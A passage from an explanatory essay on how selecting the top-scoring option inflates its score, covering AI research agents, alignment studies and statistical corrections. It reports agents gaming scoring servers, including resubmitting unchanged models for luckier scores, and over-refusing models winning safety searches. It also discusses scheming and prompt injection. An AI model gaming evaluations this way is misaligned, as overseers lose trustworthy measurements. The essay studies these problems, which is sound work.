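Co-Scientist's Elo ratings come only from a language model's judgments. Gottweis and colleagues found that higher-rated answers to difficult multiple-choice science questions were more often right. But each question had a known answer that the model might recall or work out, which makes this an easier test than ranking untested hypotheses.

The leukaemia study tested only drugs from the top of the list. Checking the ranking would require testing some low-ranked suggestions too, probably more than five. Three of the five high-ranked drugs worked. Even if none of five low-ranked drugs had worked, a difference that large in favour of the high-ranked drugs would arise by chance about one time in 12.

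Aygün and colleagues checked some of Co-Scientist's ideas against measured results. Their tree search turned 12 of the ideas into programs for combining single-cell data, and one program beat every published method. Four of nine ideas from Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes reports, led to programs that did so. These samples are too small to show which system produces better ideas. They also don't test the tournament, because that would require comparing the results of Co-Scientist's higher-rated and lower-rated ideas on the same problem.

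## Alignment research selected by benchmark score

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In two studies from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, research agents invented alignment training methods, and the best were chosen by measured score. The researchers then tested the winning methods on new data and larger models, which gives some idea of how much of a winning score carries over.

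### Learning from a weaker teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports on nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, the problem of training a capable model using only labels from a less capable one. This problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

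The score was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. EleutherAI, a research group, writes it as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak),

where "weak" is the teacher's performance, "student" is the strong model's performance after learning from the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's performance after learning from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has a PGR of 0.5. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

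Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. They shared findings and code, and each started from a different, loosely worded research direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made less progress.

As in AIRA2, the agents could not access the correct labels. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned the PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially made their test set a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore the highest of many scores on the items that guided the search. Wen and colleagues considered limiting submissions, but found that only a very strict limit, of about ten across hundreds of hours, stopped the agents from exploiting the scores.

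### Choosing the best random seed

Training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which are set by a number called the *random seed*. The same method with two different seeds produces two slightly different models. Wen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one that the server scored highest, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

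Picking the best-scoring seed inflates the score in the same way as choosing the top-scoring proposal. Suppose a method has an average PGR of 0.50, the true PGR of its models varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the test adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.07. On average, the best-scoring of 16 seeds will then have a score of about 0.65 and a true PGR of about 0.55.

Of the reported score of 0.65, 0.10 is inflation. The model's true score is 0.55, which is 0.05 above the method's average, but that lead applies only to that one trained model. Rerunning the method with new seeds gives 0.50 on average, so a team that reports 0.65 for the method overstates its average score by 0.15.

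Training the next generation on the winner can make this worse. If the new models copy the winner's answers, they also copy those that were right by luck on these test items, and the next round of selection adds more lucky answers. New seeds would not reveal the problem, because the inherited luck is tied to the test items.

A method can also use many seeds without choosing among them. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, trains 16 models, trims the outliers from their predictions, and combines the rest. This makes the predictions less erratic, and anyone who reruns the method gets the same benefit.

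The agents also found shortcuts that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher, such as exploiting patterns in the data or the way the server scored entries. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, states that the team detected and disqualified such entries. Neither account estimates how much seed selection contributed to the 0.97.

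### Inflation or failure to transfer

Ordinary luck is too small to explain the agents' lead of 0.74 PGR over the human researchers. Suppose the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 percentage points and the test set has 1,000 items. Each score then has a standard error of about 0.07 PGR. The best of 1,000 equally good submissions would score about 0.23 too high if their errors were independent, and about 0.12 too high if the errors had a correlation of 0.75. Seed selection over several generations could add more, but it would have to add over 0.5 to account for the whole lead.

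Tasks that the agents had not worked on provide better evidence. Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on checking maths answers and computer code. The top-scoring method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate on code. The researchers could adjust the methods' settings for the new tasks, though not the methods themselves, so even these scores may include some selection.

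The fall from 0.97 on chat to 0.47 on code could have two causes. Some of the 0.97 may have been inflation, which would also have disappeared on new chat questions from the same sources. The method may also work less well on code. Separating the two would require scoring the finished method once on chat questions that the server had never used. Wen and colleagues had only the test set that produced every score, so they could not tell how much each cause contributed.

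By the rough calculation above, luck might account for 0.1 or 0.2 of the fall, and most of the rest would come from the method failing to transfer. The maths result doesn't rule out inflation. A method with a true PGR of 0.80 on chat could reach 0.94 on maths, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat answers people found more helpful. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the most effective method, as does The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. But Wen and colleagues identify it as a different method, which estimates when the weak teacher's labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them, and which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat. The trial therefore provides no evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

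The best configuration that Wen and colleagues tried improved the production model's result by 0.5 points. This was within the noise, and because they picked the best of several results, the true gain could easily be zero. They blame the model's initial preferences between pairs of answers, which were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they drew out those preferences badly by asking only for a single-token choice between A and B. The result would be the same if the 0.78 score was inflated, if the method depends on features of the small models, or if the implementation was poor, and one trial is not enough to tell which is true.

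### Ten failures with several benchmarks each

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, making unsupported claims, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, training models of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour per method.

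The researchers measured each failure on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated the *headroom closed*, the share of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method covers. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% scores 43%, whereas the ordinary average is 63%. A method that makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks scores zero. A method therefore cannot win with a lucky or specialised result on just one benchmark.

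The researchers showed why this matters by running some searches on a single benchmark. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. Its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on the benchmark that guided the search, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. The benchmarks averaged about 200 test items. If the untrained model started at 50%, luck would inflate the score of the best of 150 equally good methods by at most about 19 percentage points of headroom, so most of the gain must have been specific to that benchmark.

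#### Tests outside the search

The researchers hid one more benchmark per failure from the agents. The method with the best search scores also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had no real effect, that would happen about one time in 1,000. For further tests, the researchers chose the leading method that scored best on the hidden benchmark. They acknowledge that this made the hidden benchmark a selection set, so they treated an automated audit called Petri as the final test.

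In a Petri audit, one language model invents a situation that might provoke the bad behaviour and talks to the trained model for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst thing the trained model did. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also reduced the failures on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so the audits could miss any behaviour that Claude doesn't recognise as bad.

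Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different positions in the search rankings for two failures. The table shows the methods' three-turn audit scores from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile of search scores | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

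Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom of the ranking and the middle. The winner was no better than the median method on deception and only slightly better on prompt injection. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be a limit to what can be learned from the benchmarks or to how safe small models can become, or that the gains may continue more slowly. Some of the winner's lead over the median is probably also luck, which an independent audit would remove. Four methods per failure are too few to choose among these explanations.

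#### Noisy limits on side effects

To avoid damaging the models' general abilities, the researchers rejected a method if it scored clearly below the untrained model, allowing for noise, on any of three ability tests. On the test of following instructions, the reported methods for all ten failures scored below the untrained model, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They passed because the test was too small to distinguish drops of less than about 11 to 13 points from noise. Because of the satisficer's curse, the measured abilities of methods that only just passed are probably too high.

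Without such limits, larger searches would have selected models that refused too many harmless requests. Twelve agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion parameters, using audits on ten types of harm to guide the search. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0, but the researchers rejected it for refusing too often. The best submission that met every requirement got 21.6. On a second model, with 72 billion parameters, all 12 submissions that outscored the winner also refused too often. The highest scores therefore came mainly from models that looked safe by refusing, as extremal Goodhart would predict. The winner on the larger model passed the refusal limit by only 0.001 points, which is within measurement noise.

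In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version reached an audit score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Audits of the same kind had guided the search, so the 65% may be somewhat inflated.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

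Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. The humans supplied only about four ideas per failure, so even if human ideas and agent methods had the same distribution of scores, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. Part of that lead would be inflation from noise in the scores. The researchers conclude that agents can supply promising methods at a scale humans can't match, and that humans can then refine them. They also note that the 28 participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers.

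Thirty searches in which the agents started from a human idea performed about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction.

The agents in this study also tried to exploit noise in the scores. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of these resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39, a lucky repeat, reached the top three for the alignment failure it targeted, and the researchers excluded all 39. But banning repeats does not entirely prevent methods from being selected for luck. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique, and submitting dozens of slight variations gives nearly as many chances of a lucky score as submitting the same model dozens of times.

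### Alignment work without a score

Both studies used problems with measurable results. Much alignment research has no such results, including conceptual arguments about how an advanced AI would behave and *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who all work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that automating this work could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if the AI agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

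The argument concerns tasks that lack clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a test on a small model implies about a much more capable one. On these tasks, people's approval is a poor guide to correctness. If a process favours work that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make, which reviewers don't know to look for.

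In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, suggests that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes are safe to observe. For example, it isn't safe to test whether a powerful AI is dangerous by releasing it.

Bowkis and colleagues write mainly about training agents on human approval, but selection pushes in the same direction with less force.

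#### A judge whose accuracy is near zero

Suppose a judge scores conceptual arguments, and the scores have a correlation of 0.1 with soundness and 0.8 with persuasiveness. Suppose also that soundness and persuasiveness are unrelated and that all three are normally distributed. Picking the top-scoring argument then selects mainly for persuasiveness. The top-scoring argument out of 16 will, on average, be 0.18 standard deviations sounder than a random one and 1.4 more persuasive. With 1,000 arguments, the figures are 0.32 and 2.6.

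The winner is still slightly sounder than a random argument. It would be less sound if scores correlated negatively with soundness, which could happen if careful arguments admit their own gaps and therefore persuade less. With a correlation of −0.1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 arguments would be 0.32 standard deviations less sound than a random one.

When benchmark scores have almost no correlation with soundness, the main danger is that people will believe the top-scoring research. At a correlation of 0.1, only 1% of its lead in score reflects soundness.

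Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system is unsafe. Reviewers accept a safety case for an unsafe system 10% of the time and for a safe one 60% of the time. If the developers write one safety case and the reviewers accept it, the chance that the system is unsafe falls to 4%. If the developers have agents write 16 and submit them one at a time until the reviewers accept one, an unsafe system gets through 81% of the time and a safe one almost always. Acceptance then lowers the chance that the system is unsafe from 20% to only 17%. This assumes that the reviewers judge each attempt independently. If they notice the same flaw every time, extra attempts raise an unsafe system's chance of acceptance by less.

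Combining several pieces of evidence has a similar problem. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest a new AI is not *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing its own goal. Suppose the chance of scheming was one in two beforehand, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the AI is not scheming. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same unproven assumption and so amount to one piece of evidence, the chance is still 33%. A safety assessment that treats the papers as independent could therefore be much too confident even if every paper is correct.

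The studies of how well judges rank research proposals and papers did not cover conceptual alignment arguments, so a correlation near zero for them is an assumption. Based on the argument, the risk seems serious, but its size is unknown.

#### Scored subproblems and better evaluations

The opposing view is that measurable work can accomplish much of what alignment requires. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science, from conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it. He is fairly optimistic about evaluating empirical research because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He accepts that conceptual research is harder to evaluate, but expects automated empirical research to help a great deal with automating the rest of alignment research.

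Wen and colleagues similarly think, based on their own results, that the main difficulty is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. They also hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would extend to problems without measurable outcomes. According to Anthropic's summary, a method that lets a strong model learn well from a weak teacher could train agents to judge research that people judge poorly.

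Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, citing Bowkis and colleagues.

The disagreement is mostly about whether methods that work on scored problems transfer to unscored ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that researchers can't measure this transfer directly, because that would require judging the unscored task correctly. In the weak-to-strong study, two methods that worked on maths had very different results on code, and the researchers knew this only because they had correct labels for code. On a task without labels, a team could not tell how well its method had transferred.

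Dividing a hard judgment into easier ones could help. Suppose an argument's soundness is the sum of four unrelated parts, and a judge has an accuracy of 0.5 on each. If the judge's errors on the parts are independent, adding the four scores gives an overall accuracy of 0.5, far better than 0.1. If the judge makes the same error on all four, the accuracy falls to 0.28. Bowkis and colleagues expect division to help when the smaller questions are easier to judge, but warn that current methods can't properly combine answers whose errors are related.

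Bowkis and colleagues also propose two ways to test such methods on problems with known answers. People without specialist knowledge could judge work that experts can reliably check, or agents could attempt research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends. Either test would directly measure a judge's accuracy, but on problems that are easier to check than the ones Bowkis and colleagues worry about most.

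## Correcting the winner's score and choosing better

A correction can give the team a realistic estimate of the winner's quality, which the team needs to compare the winner with an option outside the pool. It can also help the team pick a better winner if it changes how the team reviews the candidates or how much the team trusts each score.

### Scoring the winner again

The simplest way to get a realistic estimate of the winner's quality is to have new reviewers score it, because their errors did not affect which proposal won. If the winner of the 16 proposals scored 8.5, the new scores will average about 5.9, its expected true quality.

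A single fresh review still has noise of 1.73 points, so the team learns little from it. Averaging four fresh reviews reduces the noise to 0.87 points. The team also has to leave the original score out of that average. Averaging the original 8.5 with four new scores that average 5.9 gives 6.4, which is half a point too high.

Fresh scores become biased if the team uses them to choose. Suppose it drops any winner that gets less than 7 on the second review and moves on to the next-ranked proposal until one passes. The fresh score of the proposal that passes is then too high on average, because of the satisficer's curse.

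A new calculation from the old data isn't a fresh evaluation. Decision researchers often fit a statistical model to data, use it to choose a policy, and then use a model's predictions to estimate how much the policy will achieve. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) looked at 55 papers on data-driven decisions in *Management Science*, and all but two evaluated their policies this way. Such evaluations tend to be too optimistic.

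### Splitting the data

AIRA2's hidden evaluation and the 64-item check on self-improvement loops both use *sample splitting*, in which one part of the data is used to pick the winner and another part to score it.

Splitting the data makes the choice worse because the choice rests on less data. Suppose the team has four reviews of each of the 16 proposals. If it uses all four to choose, the winner is on average 1.34 points better than a random proposal, but its score is on average 1.00 point too high. If it uses two to choose and reports the average of the other two, the reported score is right on average, but the gain falls to 1.12 points. For proposals, scoring only the winner again usually takes fewer reviews, because the team needs no extra reviews of the 15 losers. Splitting makes more sense for programs, when every program has already run on every test item.

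The team can also swap the two halves, or split the data at random many times, and average the results. This uses all the data for both choosing and scoring, and depends less on any one split. But the average estimates how well choosing with half the data works, not how good any particular winner is. If the team then chooses with all four reviews, the average will be about 0.2 points too low, because the gain is 1.34 with four reviews and 1.12 with two.

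#### SIREN

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a reporting method based on repeated splits. It applies after a search has produced a shortlist of prompts or programs, and it needs test items that the search did not use.

1. SIREN randomly divides the items into two halves.
2. It scores every variant on one half and gives higher-scoring variants more weight, using a softmax function. Each weight is proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the variant's score and τ sets how evenly the weights are spread.
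3. It scores the variants on the other half and takes the weighted average.
4. It repeats this over several random splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results.

Zhang and colleagues also derived confidence intervals that account for both the noise in the scores and the noise in the weights.

They tested the method in a simulation where every variant had the same true accuracy, about 60%, and the test set had 500 items. The table shows how many percentage points too high each estimate was on average.

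| Variants tried | Winner's score on the same items | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 4.0 | −0.3 |

The inflation is close to what the formula for related errors predicts, which is 1.6 points for 3 variants and 4.3 for 50. It also distorts comparisons between teams. When one system had 50 variants and another had 3, and all were equally good, the highest score came from the system with 50 variants 94% of the time.

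Ordinary confidence intervals fail too. In a related simulation with 50 variants, the usual 95% interval around the winner's score contained the true value only 49% of the time. Whenever it missed, the whole interval lay above the true value, so the problem was its centre rather than its width.

The results on real data are harder to interpret because SIREN describes a weighted mix of the shortlist, whereas most teams deploy only the winner. Zhang and colleagues applied it to 176 combinations of language models, search methods, budgets and subjects, using maths and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The winner's score differed from SIREN's reference value by 1.85 points on average. But the weighting was so mild that a variant with 40% accuracy got only about 11% more weight than one with 30%. SIREN's figure was therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, and much of the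 difference came from comparing the best variant with a typical one.

The winner's own score differed from the value of deploying the winner by only 0.22 points on average. Real inflation could be larger, because Zhang and colleagues created the "fresh" data by resampling the same test items, so a variant that was lucky on those items counted as truly good. With about 1,200 items and ten equally good variants, the real inflation could be as high as 2 points. In one configuration they scored the variants on separate law questions that SIREN had not used, and SIREN's estimate was 0.66 points higher than the score of the same mix of variants on those questions.

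A mix helps when two variants are nearly tied, because a small change in the data can then switch the winner, and confidence intervals that ignore this are too narrow. In another simulation, intervals for picking the single best variant contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, while intervals for the mix did so 93.7% to 96.0% of the time. A team that will deploy one variant is still better off scoring that variant on new items.

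### Shrinking the score towards the average

Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy that needs no new reviews. It combines each score with what the team already knows about proposals of this kind, which statisticians call the *prior distribution*, or prior. Suppose the prior is normal with average m and standard deviation σ_q, and the scoring noise is normal with standard deviation σ_e. The best estimate of a proposal's true quality is then

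estimate = m + R · (s − m), where R = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²).

R is the reliability of the scores. The method is called *shrinkage* because the estimate is always closer to the average than the score is. For the 16 proposals, m is 5 and R is 0.25.

| Score | Estimated true quality |
|---|---|
| 8.5 | 5.9 |
| 8.0 | 5.8 |
| 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3.0 | 4.5 |

Choosing the highest estimate doesn't bias it if the prior and the noise level are correct. Each estimate is then right on average for any set of scores, and the team's choice depends only on those scores. Smith and Winkler call this approach "disciplined skepticism".

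The table compares ways of estimating the winner's true quality, in points. The typical error is the root mean square.

| Estimate | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's own score | 2.65 too high | 2.9 |
| One fresh review | 0 | 1.7 |
| Four fresh reviews | 0 | 0.87 |
| Shrunken score | 0 | 0.87 |
| Shrunken score combined with four fresh reviews | 0 | 0.61 |

In this example, shrinkage is as accurate as four fresh reviews and requires no new reviews. But the estimate depends on the prior. The winner's estimated quality is 5.3 if the team believes that the standard deviation of quality is 0.5 points, and 7.0 if the team believes it is 2 points.

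The team can estimate the prior from the scores. The average score estimates m, and disagreement between pairs of reviews of the same proposal estimates the noise. Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores gives the variance of quality. For the 16 proposals, that is 4 − 3 = 1, but with only 16 scores, the 4 has a standard error of about 1.5. In about a quarter of such pools, the variance of the scores would be below 3, and the team would conclude that all the proposals are equally good. With 200 earlier proposals, the standard error falls to about 0.4.

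Charles Stein and Willard James showed in 1961 that a form of shrinkage reduces the total squared error for three or more quantities, even when the normal prior is wrong. That guarantee covers the total error across all the proposals, not the error in the winner's score. Shrinkage will underrate a truly exceptional proposal, even if it improves most of the other estimates.

### Corrections that need no prior

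Gelman recalls that he and his co-authors considered two remedies in their 2007 paper. One was a Bayesian model that learns its prior from the data, similar to shrinkage. The other was the *parametric bootstrap*, which simulates the selection. In its simplest form, the team treats the 16 scores as true qualities, adds new noise to them, picks the top one, and records how much its simulated score exceeds its original score. Averaging this excess over many simulations gives an estimate of the inflation.

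For the 16 proposals, this estimate averages about 2.0 points, but the real inflation is 2.65. The simulation underestimates the inflation because the scores are more spread out than the true qualities, which makes the best proposal easier to identify in the simulation than in reality. Subtracting 2.0 points therefore leaves the winner's corrected score 0.65 points too high.

In *Inference on Winners* (2024), Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey instead estimate the true quality that would make the observed score typical, given that the score had to beat all the others. If the errors are independent and normal, the winner's score follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. The estimate is the true quality for which the observed score is the median of that cut-off distribution.

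This makes the estimate depend heavily on the runner-up. Suppose the winner scores 8.5 and the noise is 1.73 points. The estimate is 7.8 if the runner-up scored 7, and 4.7 if it scored 8. If the runner-up scored 8.4, the estimate is about −12, which is impossible on a ten-point form. A near tie gives very little information about the winner once the team accounts for the selection. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey therefore also offer a hybrid method, which rules out such extreme values by combining the calculation with an interval that covers all the candidates at once.

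Companies that run many experiments have a slightly different problem, because they launch every change that passes a threshold. Minyong Lee and Milan Shen of Airbnb published a correction for the combined effect of such changes in 2018. If experiment i has a true effect a_i, a standard error σ_i and a launch threshold c_i, the launched effects add up to too much by an average of

sum over all experiments of σ_i · φ((c_i − a_i)/σ_i),

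where φ is the height of the bell curve. The sum includes the experiments that the company did not launch, since they could have passed by luck. Because nobody knows the true effects, Lee and Shen substitute the measured ones.

The same formula applies when a team accepts every proposal that reaches a threshold. Suppose a team receives 100 proposals, each with a true quality of 6, and accepts any that scores at least 7. It will accept about 28 of them, and their scores will total about 58 points more than their true quality. Applying the formula to the measured scores corrects this total by about 45 points on average, which removes about three quarters of the inflation.

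*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) combines shrinkage with selection-aware methods for online experiments. In simulations and tests at Meta, the combined method had less bias and more reliable intervals than existing methods, even when the model's assumptions were clearly wrong. The method has a closed formula, so it suits systems that process many experiments.

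### When some scores are noisier than others

Shrinkage with the same m and R for every proposal can't change the ranking, because a higher score always gives a higher estimate. Shrinkage can change the choice only when the scores differ in reliability or the proposals have different priors.

A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine could be wrong by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest of these is 60. All nine boxes contain 45 coins, so the box labeled 60 looks like the best choice but holds fewer coins than the box labeled 50. With nine labels this noisy, the highest would be about 12 coins too high on average.

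The same can happen with research proposals. Suppose a team is choosing between two proposals, and the prior for each has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.

| | Familiar proposal | Novel proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Noise in the score | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Reliability | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Estimated true quality | 6.3 | 5.7 |

Suppose a novel proposal scores 1.5 points higher than a familiar one. Reviewers have seen many proposals like the familiar one and judge it fairly precisely. They have little to compare the novel one with, so its score could easily be two points off. Correcting the scores for this uncertainty makes the familiar proposal the better choice, though the novel one still has about a 30% chance of being better.

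With these numbers, the novel proposal could never win, because even a perfect score of 10 would give an estimate of only 6.0. A laboratory that applied this rule to all its proposals would fund almost no unusual ones, however highly its reviewers scored them.

The rule assumes that novel ideas are harder to judge than familiar ones but vary no more in quality. If the quality of novel ideas has a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability of the novel proposal's score rises to 0.5 and its estimate to 6.75, so the novel proposal wins. If novel ideas are also worse on average, with a mean of 4, the estimate is 6.25 and the two proposals are practically tied. Whether shrinkage is fair to novel ideas therefore depends on how often they turn out to be very good or very bad, which a laboratory can learn only by trying some of them.

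The estimate also does not account for what happens after the choice. With the original prior, the novel proposal is more than twice as likely as the familiar one to be worth 8 or more (0.5% compared with 0.2%). If a laboratory can stop a failing project early and expand a very successful one, it may reasonably prefer the less certain proposal. The laboratory could also get more reviews of the novel proposal before deciding.

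### Reviewing in stages

As Landesberg's simulation suggested, extra reviews help most when they go to the leading candidates. Suppose a team has a budget of 32 or 64 reviews, each with an accuracy of 0.5, and generating new proposals takes almost no resources. The table compares the best flat design, in which every proposal gets the same number of reviews, with a two-stage design. In the second stage, the team averages all the reviews of each remaining proposal.

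| Reviews in total | Design | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 proposals, two reviews each | 1.12 |
| 32 | 16 proposals, one review each; then four more for the top 4 | 1.29 |
| 64 | 16 proposals, four reviews each | 1.34 |
| 64 | 32 proposals, one review each; then four more for the top 8 | 1.57 |

The staged design gains about 15% more than the flat design with 32 reviews and 17% more with 64. With 32 reviews, it does nearly as well as the flat design does with 64. It does better because the first stage covers more proposals and the second gives the leaders more reviews.

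The winner of the staged design still has an inflated score. In the 64-review version, the average of its five reviews is about 0.9 points too high. Shrinkage corrects this using the reliability of five reviews (0.625). It needs no special adjustment because the estimate depends only on the reviews a proposal has received, not on why the team ordered them.

*Successive halving* extends this to several rounds. With 16 proposals and 64 reviews, each of the four rounds uses 16 reviews. Every proposal gets one review, the best 8 get two more, the best 4 get four more, and the last 2 get eight more. The finalists end up with 15 reviews each, compared with four in the flat design. However, a good proposal can drop out because of an unlucky first review, which is more likely when the first round is very noisy.

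In *racing*, the team keeps reviewing all the remaining proposals and drops one only when a statistical test shows that it is probably worse than the leader, rather than on a fixed schedule. If the proposals differ widely in quality, most drop out quickly. If they are nearly equal, racing can use up the whole budget without separating them, but then the choice hardly matters.

*Ranking and selection* is the branch of statistics that studies such problems. One of its rules divides each rival's noise by its distance from the leader and assigns reviews in proportion to the square of the result. A rival half a point behind the leader then gets 16 times as many reviews as an equally noisy rival two points behind. Another approach is to set a target, such as a 95% chance of picking the best proposal whenever it is at least one point better than the rest. For 16 proposals and reviews with a noise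 of 1.73 points, that takes about 40 reviews of each, or more than 600 in total, which is about ten times the 64 reviews that already capture most of the possible gain.

Staged reviewing and shrinkage treat uncertainty in opposite ways. A search should often give extra attention to an uncertain candidate, as Monte Carlo tree search does, because reviewing it could reveal something valuable. But the final choice should count the remaining uncertainty against the candidate, because no later review can correct a mistake. Another comment on Muehlhauser's post recommends combining the two by trying hard to disprove the apparent winner's lead, then penalising whatever uncertainty remains.

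In the last stage, the team could also use a different kind of judgment, such as direct comparisons between the finalists, which reduce ties.

### The dispute over priors

People who recommend charities have argued about shrinkage for years because they face a severe form of the unequal-noise problem. Some charities have good evidence of moderate benefits, while others have only a rough calculation suggesting enormous ones.

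Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors should not take such estimates literally, even if they are unbiased. The more surprising and the rougher an estimate is, the more a donor should rely on the prior. If the error grows with the estimate, then past a certain point a larger estimate can lead to a lower corrected value. Suppose the prior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate has a standard error as large as the estimate itself. An estimate of 1 then shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01.

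Muehlhauser likewise concluded that some scepticism is justified and the solution is to combine the analysis with a prior. One commenter objected that it was not obvious which prior to use. Another said that the method works when all options have the same prior, but doesn't solve the harder case where the priors differ.

Chris Smith's main criticism in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (April 2019) is that nobody knows the right prior for most real decisions, so adding one does not remove the curse. In his view, it replaces a hard question with another that looks more precise but is no easier. He suggested alternatives such as preferring options that look good under several different models, being wary of those that look good under only one, and gathering more information.

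His critics replied that the method removes the curse if its inputs are right, though people may disagree about those inputs. They also asked how anyone could adjust for the curse without at least implicitly using probabilities, since judging a claim too good to be true requires a belief about what is normal. Another suggestion was to try a range of reasonable priors and favour options whose ranking stays the same across them, which is close to what Smith himself recommended.

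The disagreement continues. A commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), an introduction to the optimizer's curse, prefers GiveWell's "cluster thinking" to a single model with a Bayesian correction. Cluster thinking weighs several independent arguments and limits the influence of each.

Smith's objection is strongest for options with no obvious comparison group, such as a unique research programme. It is weaker for 16 proposals that one model wrote on one topic, because earlier proposals from the same model show how much quality varies, at least as reviewers see it. The exact prior also has no effect on which proposal wins if all the scores are equally noisy.

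When the prior does matter, the team can calculate the standard deviation of quality at which the decision changes. Suppose it must choose between the winning proposal, with a score of 8.5, and an existing project worth 6.5. The winner is the better choice only if the standard deviation of the proposals' quality is more than 1.5 points. The team needs to know only whether the standard deviation could plausibly be above 1.5, not whether it is 0.8 or 1.2. Similarly, the novel proposal beats the familiar one when the quality of novel ideas has a standard deviation of more than about 1.5.

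### Errors that the second evaluation shares

All these methods assume either that the second evaluation's errors are independent of the errors that helped the winner win, or that the errors average zero before selection. None of them corrects a bias that both evaluations share.

Suppose again that one proposal in ten is polished and that reviewers give polished proposals three extra points. In a pool of 16, the winner is polished 48% of the time and has an average true quality of 5.7. New reviewers with the same taste for polish will give the winner an average score of about 7.2, no matter how many the team asks.

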